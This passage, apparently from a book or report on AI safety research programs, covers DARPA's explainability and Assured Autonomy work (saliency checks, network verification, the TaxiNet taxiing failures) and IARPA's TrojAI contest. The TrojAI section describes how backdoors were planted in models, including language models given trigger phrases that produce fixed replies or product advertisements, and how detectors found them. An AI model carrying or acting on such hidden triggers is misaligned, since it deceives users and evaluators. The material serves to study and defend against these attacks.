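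*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two of the methods as fully passing. Several others gave mixed results. For example, the signs of a map's values might change completely while the map still looked much the same to a person.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the tests have a weakness too, because their results depend on the images used. If a picture contains only one object, a map may highlight it whether or not the network has learned anything. When the study used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backprop passed. This reverses part of the original finding, but the principle behind the tests still holds, because a map that stays the same whatever the model has learned is useless for finding the model's faults.

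The criticism applies less to some of the XAI teams than to saliency maps in general. Raytheon BBN's team used GradCAM, which passed the original tests. Oregon State's maps measured how the agent responded to changes in the game, so they depended on the agent by design. But the findings show why satisfaction ratings are a poor proxy for an explanation's quality, since users could easily give high marks to a tidy outline that has nothing to do with the model. A good evaluation has to test both whether an explanation matches the model and whether it helps people, and only the second test requires human participants.

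### A toolkit and a line of research

The program's managers defend it in their retrospective as a catalyst for the whole field. DARPA's money and the program's name drew attention to explainability, and the thousands of papers that Suh and colleagues found show how large the subject became. It is unclear how much of this growth DARPA caused, because Gunning and Aha list workshops and methods from the program's first year or earlier, and the spread of neural networks would have created demand for explanations anyway.

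DARPA also required the teams to deliver software. Kitware, a company on the team led by the University of California, Berkeley, collected code and other results from the program in the open-source Explainable AI Toolkit. Since the program ended, Kitware has developed the toolkit's saliency software further with funding from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which uses such tools to test AI systems. There is no good evidence yet that the toolkit has prevented accidents or helped operators catch dangerous failures in service.

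The program's most important contribution to AI safety may have come from a method called network dissection, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed to find out what individual neurons in a network respond to. They took images in which people had outlined objects such as wheels and trees, marked the regions where a neuron was most active, and calculated

*match = area where both overlap / total area that either covers*

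Researchers at MIT labeled a neuron a wheel detector if its active regions matched the outlines of wheels well enough. MIT belonged to Raytheon BBN's team, which planned to use such labels in its system's explanations. One explanation might be that an object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars.

A good match does not prove that the network uses the neuron to recognize wheels. In a later XAI-funded paper, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), David Bau and colleagues switched off selected neurons and measured which abilities the network lost. Bau went on to lead an interpretability group at Northeastern University and helped develop methods for locating and editing facts stored in language models. Interpretability researchers still label a part of a network by what activates it, then change that part to see what happens.

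In 2015, two years before DARPA's program began, MIT researchers had already reported neurons that detect objects, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paid for much of the later work. But the program funded this line of research at an early stage, when it had no obvious military use. It could do so partly because the teams were free to choose their own problems. If every team had been tested on how well analysts sort videos, MIT might have had little reason to study single neurons.

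The program's managers did not present this work as preparation for dangerous AI. In the 2021 retrospective, they remarked that the "AI apocalypse" had become "a distant curiosity", which is good evidence that alignment was not among their main concerns when the program ended. This fits the 2016 briefing, which dealt with users who don't understand a system, not with systems that might deceive them.

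The managers' retrospective is much weaker evidence that the program drew researchers away from alignment. It was written after the work was finished, so it can't have influenced what the teams did, and it doesn't show what the teams would have studied without DARPA's money. It also doesn't address how large the risk was. Methods the program supported later became useful to alignment researchers, and by 2026 DARPA had put interpretability on its AI Forge list.

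## Assured Autonomy and proofs about learned controllers

An explanation can help find a fault in a neural network, but it can't show that no faults remain. DARPA's Assured Autonomy program, scheduled for 2018 to 2022, aimed to provide stronger evidence that a vehicle is safe even if some of its parts learned their behavior from data. Researchers have since proved useful facts about several small networks and shown how often a network that steers an aircraft along a runway could fail.

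### The problem DARPA set

Engineers usually support a safety claim with an assurance case, a structured argument like the safety case that UL 4600 requires for driverless cars. In *Assured Autonomy*, a briefing to bidders, program manager Neema (2017) used brakes to show where this approach fails. When a driver presses a pedal and electronics apply the brakes, engineers can model each part and check that it works. But if a neural network controls the brakes using camera images, nobody has written down the rule it follows, and the road will never look exactly like the training images.

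DARPA's program page, *Assured Autonomy*, calls such a network a learning-enabled component and notes that existing assurance methods assume a system stops learning once it is in use. DARPA instead wanted "continual assurance", in which engineers would make a provisional safety claim at design time and software would keep checking and updating the claim as the vehicle and its surroundings changed.

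Testing alone was not a realistic alternative. Neema cited an estimate by RAND, a research organization, that showing driverless cars are 20% safer than people would take 11 billion miles of testing, 500 years and $6 billion. The rule of three gives a much lower figure, 210 million miles, because that is for showing only that they are equally safe. Neema gave bidders a set of illustrative targets and asked them to propose their own.

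| Measure | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers needed to describe the system's state | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Learned components | 1–2 | 2–4 | 4–6 |
| Computing overhead of monitoring | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Pieces of conditional evidence in the assurance case | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Physical trials, compared with current practice | One tenth | One hundredth | One thousandth |

The last row sets the most ambitious target. Neema put current practice at 10,000 to 100,000 physical trials, so the final target was 10 to 100. A hundred trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 3%. Evidence for a lower failure rate would have to come from proofs, simulations and monitors.

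### Vehicles in the air, on land and under the sea

Neema separated the companies that supplied test vehicles from the teams that built assurance tools, and no bidder could win both kinds of contract. The vehicle suppliers also wrote the challenge problems, so a toolmaker couldn't pick a task that suited its tool, as teams in the explainability program eventually could.

| Setting | Vehicle and evaluator | Assurance teams | Task |
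|---|---|---|---|
| Air | Small test aircraft and flight simulator, Boeing | University of California, Berkeley; Collins Aerospace; SGT | Follow a runway's centerline and avoid obstacles |
| Land | Polaris MRZR, a light military vehicle, US Army | HRL Laboratories | Follow a planned path around obstacles |
| Sea | Autonomous underwater vehicle, Northrop Grumman | Vanderbilt University; University of Pennsylvania | Inspect structures on the seafloor without a map |

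DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) reports successful demonstrations on all three vehicles after 18 months. On the army's vehicle, HRL's software sorted lidar points into ground and obstacles, as Stanley had to do in the 2005 desert race, but HRL had proved that its method satisfied certain mathematical properties. For the undersea vehicle, most of the gains DARPA reports are savings in time and energy, which improve capability more than safety. The agency gives no failure rates for any of the vehicles, and Neema said that the technology needed a lot more work before anyone could deploy it.

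### Proving bounds on a network's output

A verifier is a program that takes a network, a set of inputs and a property the output should have. It tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the set or to find a counterexample. A test checks one input at a time.

A very small network shows how such a proof works. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Suppose that a network with two ReLU neurons calculates

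*y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1), for x from −0.5 to 2*

and that the vehicle is safe only if *y* is at least 0. The simplest approach is to work out the lowest and highest value that each part can take.

1. *x + 1* lies between 0.5 and 3, and so does *ReLU(x + 1)*.
2. *x − 1* lies between −1.5 and 1, so *ReLU(x − 1)* lies between 0 and 1.
3. *y* therefore lies between 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 and 3 − 0 = 3.

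These bounds are correct, but they don't prove that *y* is at least 0. The lower bound combines the smallest value of the first part, which occurs at *x* = −0.5, with the largest value of the second, which occurs at *x* = 2. No single *x* can produce both. The verifier can get better bounds by splitting the range at *x* = 1, where the second neuron switches on.

| Range of *x* | *ReLU(x + 1)* | *ReLU(x − 1)* | Bounds on *y* |
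|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 2 | 0 | 0.5 to 2 |
| 1 to 2 | 2 to 3 | 0 to 1 | 1 to 3 |

In both halves *y* is at least 0.5, which completes the proof. The upper bound of 3 is still too high, since *y* never exceeds 2, but the safety property doesn't depend on it.

Splitting requires much more computation in larger networks. Each neuron whose input could be positive or negative gives the verifier two cases, so *n* such neurons give up to 2ⁿ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. Verifiers usually avoid checking most of these individually because a good bound can settle a huge group at once. But Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, note that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

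Better bounds reduce the need to split. A method called CROWN encloses each ReLU between straight lines and keeps track of how they depend on the original input. In the example, *ReLU(x − 1)* never rises above the line *0.4(x + 0.5)*, which joins its values at the two ends of the range. *ReLU(x + 1)* is always just *x + 1*. Hence

*y ≥ (x + 1) − 0.4(x + 0.5) = 0.6x + 0.8 ≥ 0.5*

This proves the property without any split, because the verifier no longer treats the two parts as if they could vary independently.

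Verifiers often run out of memory on graphics chips. Vorobyov and Ilyushin halved peak memory by dividing the work between two chips. For deeper networks, however, their method had to use simple intervals in places, and in one network with six hidden layers the bounds changed by more than 700. Another method left the bounds unchanged but reduced peak memory by only 34–39%.

### Monitors and fallback controllers

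A proof applies only to the inputs it covers, so a vehicle also needs a way to detect when its camera produces inputs outside that set. Vanderbilt University's *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems (ALC)* describes monitors based on a statistical method called inductive conformal prediction.

1. Engineers set aside *n* ordinary examples that the network did not train on and score how unusual each one is.
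2. During operation, the monitor scores each new input and counts the set-aside examples that are at least as unusual. Call this number *k*.
3. The monitor calculates *p = (k + 1) / (n + 1)*.
4. If *p* falls below a threshold, the vehicle hands control to a simpler controller.

If only four of 999 examples are at least as unusual as the new input, *p* is 0.005. If the new input comes from the same source as the examples, *p* will be 0.01 or lower at most 1% of the time, which limits false alarms. The calculation doesn't limit how often the monitor misses an unfamiliar input, which is the more dangerous mistake. Even at a 1% false alarm rate, a monitor that checks one image a second would raise about 36 false alarms an hour unless it combined evidence from several images.

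Live exercises with Boeing's aircraft tested this kind of arrangement. The software steered around obstacles it detected, and when the camera feed became noisy or obscured, it stopped the aircraft until it could safely continue. DARPA doesn't say how often the monitors missed a problem or stopped the aircraft for no reason.

The aircraft also has to stop in time. If it is taxiing at 5 meters per second and brakes at 2 meters per second squared, it needs 6.25 meters to stop, plus another 5 meters if the monitor takes a second to react. This is manageable on a runway, but an aircraft cannot stop in flight, so the fallback controller has to keep it flying safely without the failed component, which is much harder.

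### Updating the assurance case

An assurance case divides a large claim into smaller ones until each is supported by evidence. Neema called evidence about a learned component "conditional" because it counts only while certain conditions hold. Monitors would check those conditions during operation. If a condition no longer held, the software would lower the confidence assigned to every claim that depended on it.

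Suppose that an aircraft will stay near the centerline as long as its position estimate is accurate and its steering works. Then

*P(aircraft strays) ≤ P(estimate is wrong) + P(steering fails)*

If these chances are 1% and 0.1%, the aircraft has at most a 1.1% chance of straying. If the light changes and the chance of a wrong estimate rises to 30%, the limit rises to 30.1%, and the aircraft should stop. Galois' *Assured Learning*, which describes one contractor's project, sets out a similar plan. When a design assumption failed, the software would reassess the level of assurance, then warn the user or change its own behavior.

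It is hard to know that the new figure should be 30%. Engineers can estimate the network's error rate in conditions they have tested, but the update matters most in untested conditions. Large arguments make this worse. If a claim depends on 1,000 pieces of evidence, as in Neema's final target, and each has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the sum reaches 100% and the limit is useless. DARPA's account of the first phase describes monitors and fallback maneuvers but gives no example of an assurance case changing during a run.

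### Failures in the taxiing system

The aircraft problem produced the program's most informative results. Boeing's experimental system, TaxiNet, used a camera on the right wing. From each image, a neural network estimated the aircraft's distance from the runway centerline and its heading error. A conventional controller used these estimates to set the steering angle. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 meters of the centerline.

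In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tried to make the taxiing system fail. The Berkeley researchers on the team did not know at first which images Boeing had used for training, so they could not tell where the training data might have gaps. They used the VerifAI toolkit to choose test conditions and a commercial flight simulator to run the tests. The aircraft started up to 8 meters from the centerline and up to 30 degrees off course, at any time between 6 am and 6 pm, in weather from clear to stormy.

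Since many runs started far from the centerline, the researchers relaxed Boeing's rule. The aircraft had to get within 1.5 meters of the centerline in the first 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of a 30-second run. VerifAI also scored how close each run came to breaking the rule:

*margin = the largest value, over start times s from 0 to 10 seconds, of the smallest value of (1.5 − distance from centerline) from s onwards*

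A positive margin means that the run met the rule, and a negative one shows by how many meters it failed.

In more than 4,000 random runs, TaxiNet met the relaxed rule 55.2% of the time, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1% of the runs. These results showed that the system was far from safe, but they don't estimate how often it would fail at a real airport, because the runs included unusual weather and awkward starting positions more often than real operations would.

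The researchers then looked for causes. TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning. About 1,450 meters down the runway, where another runway crossed it and hid the markings, the margin fell to about −30, so the aircraft ended up more than 30 meters from the centerline. More surprisingly, TaxiNet also struggled on bright, clear afternoons. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's shadow moved across the image after noon, and when they turned off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared.

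They also gave the controller the aircraft's true position and heading instead of the network's estimates. The controller then met the rule in every case that had previously failed, which meant that the network's estimates had caused the failures.

| Version | Runs that met the relaxed rule | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on varied conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
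| Retrained on more evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with extra images of difficult places | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining helped a great deal without adding to the number of training images. Some of the gain probably came from using new training images from the same range of conditions as the tests, so it might be smaller in other conditions. The last version did better at the intersection but worse than the other retrained versions along the rest of the runway. In a separate attempt, the researchers added intersection images to an already retrained network, and its success rate fell from 82% to 73%. Fremont and colleagues say a 14% failure rate is not good enough for a safety-critical system, although Boeing never intended to deploy this prototype.

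### Proving that a simpler version stays on the runway

Searching for failures cannot prove that none exist. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) tried to prove, for the same task, that the aircraft would stay on the runway and move towards its center. NASA and the National Science Foundation funded the work.

Their controller was much simpler than a typical vision system. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) introduced it as a network with just 32 ReLU neurons, a size chosen partly to make verification faster. According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), the researchers shrank the original color images from 200 by 360 pixels to 8 by 16 and converted them to grayscale. This reduced each image from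 216,000 numbers to 128.

Even 128 numbers are too many to divide into cells, because cutting each pixel's range in half would give 2¹²⁸ cells, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Most combinations of pixels also look nothing like a runway, so it is unclear which images the proof should cover. Katz and colleagues solved both problems with a generator, a second network that produces runway images. The proof then took five steps.

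1. They trained the generator on 10,000 simulated images. Its inputs were the aircraft's distance from the centerline, its heading error and two numbers that accounted for other visual differences, such as which part of the dashed centerline was in view.
2. They joined the generator to the controller. The combined network had four inputs in place of 128.
3. They divided the possible positions and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier calculated the smallest and largest steering angles that any generated image could cause.
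4. They used equations for the aircraft's motion to work out every cell that it could reach next.
5. They worked backwards from the runway's edges to find every cell from which the aircraft might leave the runway. They also worked forwards from the starting positions to find where the aircraft could end up.

The steering rule and the equations of motion were

*φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ*

*p → p + vΔt sin θ*

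*θ → θ + (v / L) Δt tan φ*

where *p* is the distance from the centerline in meters, *θ* is the heading error in degrees and *φ* is the steering angle. The speed *v* was 5 meters per second, the distance *L* between the front and back wheels was 5 meters, and *Δt* was the time between steps. An aircraft 5 meters to one side and pointing 10 degrees further away would therefore steer back by 8.1 degrees.

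The proof succeeded for most of the runway. An aircraft that started anywhere on the runway with a reasonably small heading error would not leave it. If the heading error was under 10 degrees, the aircraft would reach a small region near the center within 16 seconds and stay there. The result was inconclusive for an aircraft near the edge and pointing outwards, which probably would not have had time to turn.

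The proof is consistent with the failures that Fremont and colleagues found, because it was about a different network and covered only images that the generator could produce. The training images came from a 200-meter stretch of runway, and Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work. They measured how far each training image was from the nearest generated one, and most were close. But this check could not test conditions missing from the training images, such as an afternoon shadow.

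A later test shows how much the choice of images matters. *SAVER* (2024) added random noise to every pixel and started the aircraft 5 meters from the centerline, pointing 10 degrees off course. After 100 meters, or 20 seconds of taxiing, the aircraft was less than 90% likely to be within 1 meter of the centerline. This result is compatible with the earlier proof, whose region near the center may be wider than 1 meter, but a proof about clean images does not cover images from a noisy camera.

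### Specifying a centerline and specifying a pedestrian

Researchers could state the taxiing requirement precisely, because distance from a centerline is a number. The simulator provides the true distance, so anyone can check whether it is below 1.5 meters. Pedestrians have no comparable definition in terms of pixels. An image of one may show a child in a costume, someone bending to tie a shoe, or a pair of legs behind a parked van. Engineers use neural networks to detect pedestrians largely because they cannot write a complete rule for recognizing them.

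Researchers therefore usually prove a weaker property called local robustness. They start with an image *x₀* that a person has labeled and that the network classifies correctly, then try to prove that

*the label stays the same for every image x with |x − x₀| ≤ ε in every pixel*

where *ε* is a small change in brightness. This is a proxy for recognizing the object. It shows that slight changes to one picture of a pedestrian won't fool the network, but it says nothing about the next pedestrian. It may also be false even for a network that does well on ordinary tests. In a 2026 competition, researchers tried to verify three traffic-sign networks, two of which classified more than 95% of German test images correctly. The best verifier found counterexamples in 36 of 45 cases and proved none of the properties.

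Fremont and colleagues avoided the problem by specifying what the whole aircraft should do and using a simulator to generate the images. The same approach can work for pedestrians. An engineer can require a car to stop before it reaches any person in a simulated street, because the simulator stores each person's position. But the results then apply only to the people and streets that the simulator can generate.

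### How large a network can researchers verify?

The best evidence on this comes from the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020. It applies the common task method without a government agency in charge. Researchers propose networks and properties, and the organizers run every verifier on hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools and 30 sets, with 3,618 problems in total.

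A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so a guess is worthwhile only if it is at least about 94% likely to be right. This scoring suits a contest about proofs much better than the AI Cyber Challenge's lenient treatment of guesses would.

The winning verifier in 2026, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, either by proving the property or by finding a counterexample. Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months using Claude Code, came second. The table shows the winner's results on some of the networks.

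| Network | Parameters | What the verifier had to check | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Advice over ranges of positions and speeds | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Label stays the same after small pixel changes | 123 of 200 |
| Taxiing controller joined to an image generator | 203,000 | Steering stays close to a simple formula | 60 of 60 |
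| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Label stays the same after small pixel changes | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Label stays the same after changes to one or more pixels | 18 of 18 |

Vanderbilt's project named the largest of these, VGG-16, as an example of the size its methods should handle. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the VGG-16 properties. Four tools solved at least one of them, but Vanderbilt's verifier, NNV, was not among the four. The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. Some of the VGG-16 problems involve a change to a single pixel, while the winner failed on more than a third of the problems for the much smaller transformers, which use the same basic design as language models.

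Another tool, ACT, reported that it had proved all 200 transformer properties. That could be an advance, but nobody knows the correct answers, and ACT gave wrong answers on some other problems. A proof is only as reliable as the software that produces it, and eight of the 13 tools lost points in the main track for a wrong answer or a missing or invalid counterexample. The organizers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

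Language models are still far beyond what this kind of proof can handle. The competition's closest problem uses two small classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each, one of which recognizes when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. A larger model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier checks a region of such lists, so the proof doesn't cover the larger model. Even for these small classifiers, 662 of the 1,080 properties turned out to be false.

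The number of possible inputs is also a problem. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the pieces of text a model reads, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token texts. A verifier that can only observe the model's answers may have to test all of them. A proof about a language model therefore needs a restricted set of inputs whose structure the verifier can exploit, which excludes most of what people type into a chatbot.

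### What outlasted the program

DARPA promised a public set of tools, and its program page still directs visitors to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal for them. The portal's *Call for Papers* page contains an advertisement for a 2024 conference, thousands of words of placeholder Latin, and a one-line description of Vanderbilt's design software. *Assured Autonomy* (2022), a short profile by the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, shows that military testers knew about the program, but it describes only goals, not use.

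Researchers still use the program's ideas and test problems, though other agencies and companies paid for much of the work. Taylor Johnson, who co-led Vanderbilt's project, helps organize VNN-COMP, where NNV came fifth in the main track in 2026. The competition's problem sets include a taxiing network based on the one that Katz and colleagues verified.

The competition's best-known networks, which predate the program, are 45 small networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons and five inputs that describe the two aircraft. The properties to be checked are easy to state. For example, the network must not indicate that all is clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. In 2017, checking the properties took anywhere from seconds to days, and some checks never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186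 problems with a time limit of under two minutes per problem.

This is real progress in verification, but it doesn't mean that the networks are safe. In 47 of the 186 problems, the correct answer was a counterexample. The networks are also becoming less useful as a test, since the best tools now get full marks. Researchers have responded by writing new properties for them and altering them to make verification harder. A familiar benchmark makes tools easy to compare over the years, but it also gives developers a reason to keep improving their tools on five-input networks when most vehicles rely on cameras.

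Aviation regulators have shown some interest. In 2023, Collins Aerospace, which worked with Boeing in the program, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published a report on how formal methods could support the approval of learned components. The report does not set a standard for what evidence a regulator will accept from manufacturers. Collins also contributed networks to VNN-COMP that predict how long an aircraft part will last. Seven tools solved all 62 problems in that set, including some that check whether the prediction moves in the right direction as a part's condition changes.

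DARPA's successor program, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), tries to make the systems themselves easier to verify. It combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning, which uses explicit rules and logic. For example, a network might identify the objects around a vehicle, while written rules decide what the vehicle may do. Engineers can check those rules much as they check conventional software. Ladner and colleagues list ANSR among their funders, so the program also supports work on verifying ordinary networks. That work will still be necessary because a rule about pedestrians can't protect those the network fails to recognize.

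## Tests for hidden backdoors and adversarial attacks

A verifier can check a neural network only against a property that someone has written down, which is little help if an attacker has chosen how the network will fail. Two government programs, both announced in 2019, tested defenses against such attackers. TrojAI looked for backdoors, which are behaviors planted in a model during training that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies much as DARPA does for the military, ran the program. DARPA's program, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), dealt with inputs that fool models nobody has tampered with.

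Backdoors also matter to alignment researchers because a backdoored model behaves well until some condition holds. TrojAI therefore came closest of these programs to testing for hidden misbehavior.

### How TrojAI worked

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organized TrojAI as a series of rounds. For each round, NIST and its partners trained a set of models and planted backdoors in about half of them. *Trojan Detection Evaluation*, by Majurski, Juba and colleagues, gives the example of a network that reads traffic signs. If its training data include a few stop signs with yellow squares on them, each labeled as a speed limit sign, the network can learn to read stop signs with yellow squares as speed limit signs. It still reads ordinary stop signs correctly, so a normal accuracy test would not reveal the problem.

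NIST published some of the models, with labels showing which ones had backdoors, and kept the rest secret. Teams submitted their detectors as software, which NIST ran on its own machines with no internet connection. Each detector had to give the probability that each secret model contained a backdoor. Outside researchers could also enter, and the results went on a public leaderboard. The tests resembled the situation of an organization that has bought or downloaded a model and cannot see how the developer trained it.

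Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, count 19,264 models over the whole program, ranging from tiny networks that classify PDF files to language models with up to 9 billion parameters. NIST also made the rounds harder by training some models to ignore the trigger when it appeared on the wrong kind of object, and by giving teams fewer labeled models to learn from. Teams had 1,000 in the first round, in June 2020, but only 12 in the language model round of April 2024.

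### Cross-entropy and the area under the curve

TrojAI first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which penalizes a detector according to how little probability it gave to the right answer. If *p* is the probability that the detector assigned to the truth, the penalty for one model is

*penalty = −ln p*

and the score is the average over all models, so lower is better. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.69. In the early rounds, the target was half that, about 0.345.

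TrojAI later switched to the area under the ROC curve (AUC). If each backdoored model is paired with each clean one, AUC is the share of pairs in which the detector gives the backdoored model the higher probability. Guessing scores about 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The two metrics can give sharply different results, as in this example with four models.

| Model | Detector A's probability of a backdoor | Detector B's probability of a backdoor |
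|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Backdoored | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Clean | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Clean | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| **Cross-entropy** | 0.27 | 0.99 |
| **AUC** | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both detectors rank the models perfectly, but B's cross-entropy is worse than guessing because it assigned a very high probability of a backdoor to a clean model. Similarly, in August 2020, a detector from Indiana University had an AUC of 0.71 but a cross-entropy of 6.19. Teams learned to avoid such penalties by keeping their probabilities away from 0 and 1. According to Reese and colleagues, teams spent significant time on these adjustments, which improved their scores without making their detectors any better at distinguishing clean models from backdoored ones.

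AUC removed that incentive, but it measures only how well a detector ranks models. A ranking doesn't show where to draw the line between safe and suspicious, and an organization with one downloaded model has nothing to rank it against. The even split between clean and backdoored models also makes detectors look more reliable than they would be where backdoors are rare. Suppose a detector flags 90% of backdoored models and 10% of clean ones. In a TrojAI round, nine out of ten flagged models would have a backdoor. If only one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, as might be true of a public model library, fewer than one in 100 flagged models would.

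### Results from round to round

Most teams settled on one of two methods. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that makes the model misbehave, which takes a lot of computing but can produce evidence a person can inspect. Weight analysis calculates statistics from the model's internal numbers, or weights, and compares them with the same statistics from models known to be clean or backdoored, without running the model on any input.

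In the rounds from June 2020 to January 2022, which covered image classifiers and several language tasks, the best trigger inversion results had AUCs between 0.91 and 0.95, but results varied much more in later rounds.

| Round | Type of model | Trigger inversion (AUC) | Weight analysis (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Object detectors | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | Image classifiers | 0.86 | 0.99 |
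| February 2023 | Object detectors | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| July 2023 | Agents in a simple maze | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| August 2023 | Agents in a randomized maze | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| November 2023 | Android malware detectors | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| February 2024 | Network traffic classifiers | 0.71 | 0.72 |

The most informative comparison is between the two object detection rounds. The models in the first round were trained on one dataset and had only two designs, so a classifier could learn what clean and backdoored examples of each design looked like. When NIST used more datasets and designs six months later, the score for weight analysis fell from 0.96 to 0.75, while the score for trigger inversion fell only slightly. The poor results on network traffic may be partly because teams had only 48 labeled models to learn from.

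### Signs of how NIST made the models

Some backdoor detectors learned features of the test set. NIST trained models from scratch where it could, each from different random starting weights. That was not feasible for the language models, so NIST fine-tuned copies of public ones, as it also did for object detection models. A backdoor detector could then compare a suspect model with the public original and look for odd changes, which made detection significantly easier.

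The accuracy of one simple form of weight analysis could depend heavily on the models' starting weights. It scored between 0.96 and 1.00 on three designs of image classifier from the September 2022 round, in which models typically started from shared, pretrained weights. On models from a separate 2022 competition that started from random weights, it did no better than guessing on two of the four tasks, with AUCs of 0.54 and 0.44. Sorting the weights by size before comparing them raised these scores to 0.87 and 0.90. The backdoors had therefore left a trace in the weights, but the original method could find it only when the models' weights were already aligned.

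NIST also ran each detector from three early image rounds on the other rounds' models. Many did badly outside their own round, though the team from Purdue and Rutgers produced detectors that carried over better each time. A later analysis found that detectors worked well despite changes in a model's design but were extremely sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. No test set could cover many combinations of settings. The February 2021 round had 288 secret test models, while the settings NIST could control had roughly 900 million possible combinations.

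Keeping the test models secret worked well. Teams could submit again about every 12 hours, so they could have gradually fitted their detectors to the secret models, as speech researchers in 1987 risked doing with their test sentences. NIST checked for this with a second secret set that it used less often. Detectors often did worse on the secret models than on the published ones, but about equally well on both secret sets.

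### Perfect scores on language models

In the April 2024 round, detectors from four teams scored an AUC of 1.00 on language models, but the backdoors in that round were unusually easy to find. The scores are therefore compatible with Reese and colleagues' conclusion that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible".

Each backdoor linked a fixed trigger phrase to a fixed reply. A model that has learned such a reply will usually complete it when given the first word, even without the trigger. BAIT, the detector from Purdue's group, exploited this. It tried each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary as a possible first word and looked for a continuation that the model kept producing with high confidence, whatever the prompt. Models also completed the triggers from their first words. After training on the phrase "mercury laboratory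 thermometer", a model given "mercury" would supply the other two words.

The round had only 12 secret models, but BAIT's perfect ranking was unlikely to be luck. If half the models had backdoors, random guessing would have had about a 1 in 900 chance of ranking them perfectly. BAIT's developers also tested it on 125 language models, including three closed OpenAI models that they had fine-tuned. They report an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for existing methods that they adapted to the task. Most of the backdoors in this larger test again produced fixed replies, so the test doesn't show how well BAIT would detect a backdoor that changes a model's behavior less predictably.

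NIST's entry rules also made the round easier, because a backdoored model was admitted only if every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute later took the best detectors from the four teams with perfect scores and ran them on 12 models with less reliable triggers. The results varied widely, and in the worst case the AUC fell to about the level of guessing. In a similar experiment with smaller question-answering models, however, the median detector's AUC fell by less than 0.05. Weak backdoors still matter in practice, because a model used by millions of people can do harm even if its trigger works only occasionally.

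In October 2024, NIST planted a more flexible behavior in its next language models. When the trigger appeared, the model answered the question and then advertised a fictional product. The models generated advertisements that were not in their training data, so there was no single reply to search for.

NIST used models of this generation to test whether teams could remove a backdoor. It scored them by

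*fidelity = share of the backdoor's success rate removed × share of general ability kept*

For example, a method that removes 60% of a backdoor's effect and keeps 90% of the model's ability scores 0.54. The best entry on the leaderboard that Reese and colleagues reproduce scored 0.52. Even that score overstates the entry's success, because clean models automatically get full marks for removal. If half the models were clean, a team that changed nothing would score about 0.5. One team scored at least 0.94 on image classifiers, so removal is possible in easier cases, but it remains unsolved for language models.

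### Faults that nobody planted

False alarms were a problem throughout TrojAI. Some clean models had learned misleading shortcuts, such as predicting a cow wherever there is grass, and a detector could mistake these "natural trojans" for planted ones. Detectors also detected adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a normally trained model. An attacker can make them without access to the training data.

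GARD aimed to defend against such inputs. When it launched the program, DARPA (2019) described an altered stop sign that a person would read easily but a car's software mistook for a 45 mph speed limit sign. Defenses at the time mostly protected against specific attacks their designers had in mind, and DARPA wanted ones that would work more broadly.

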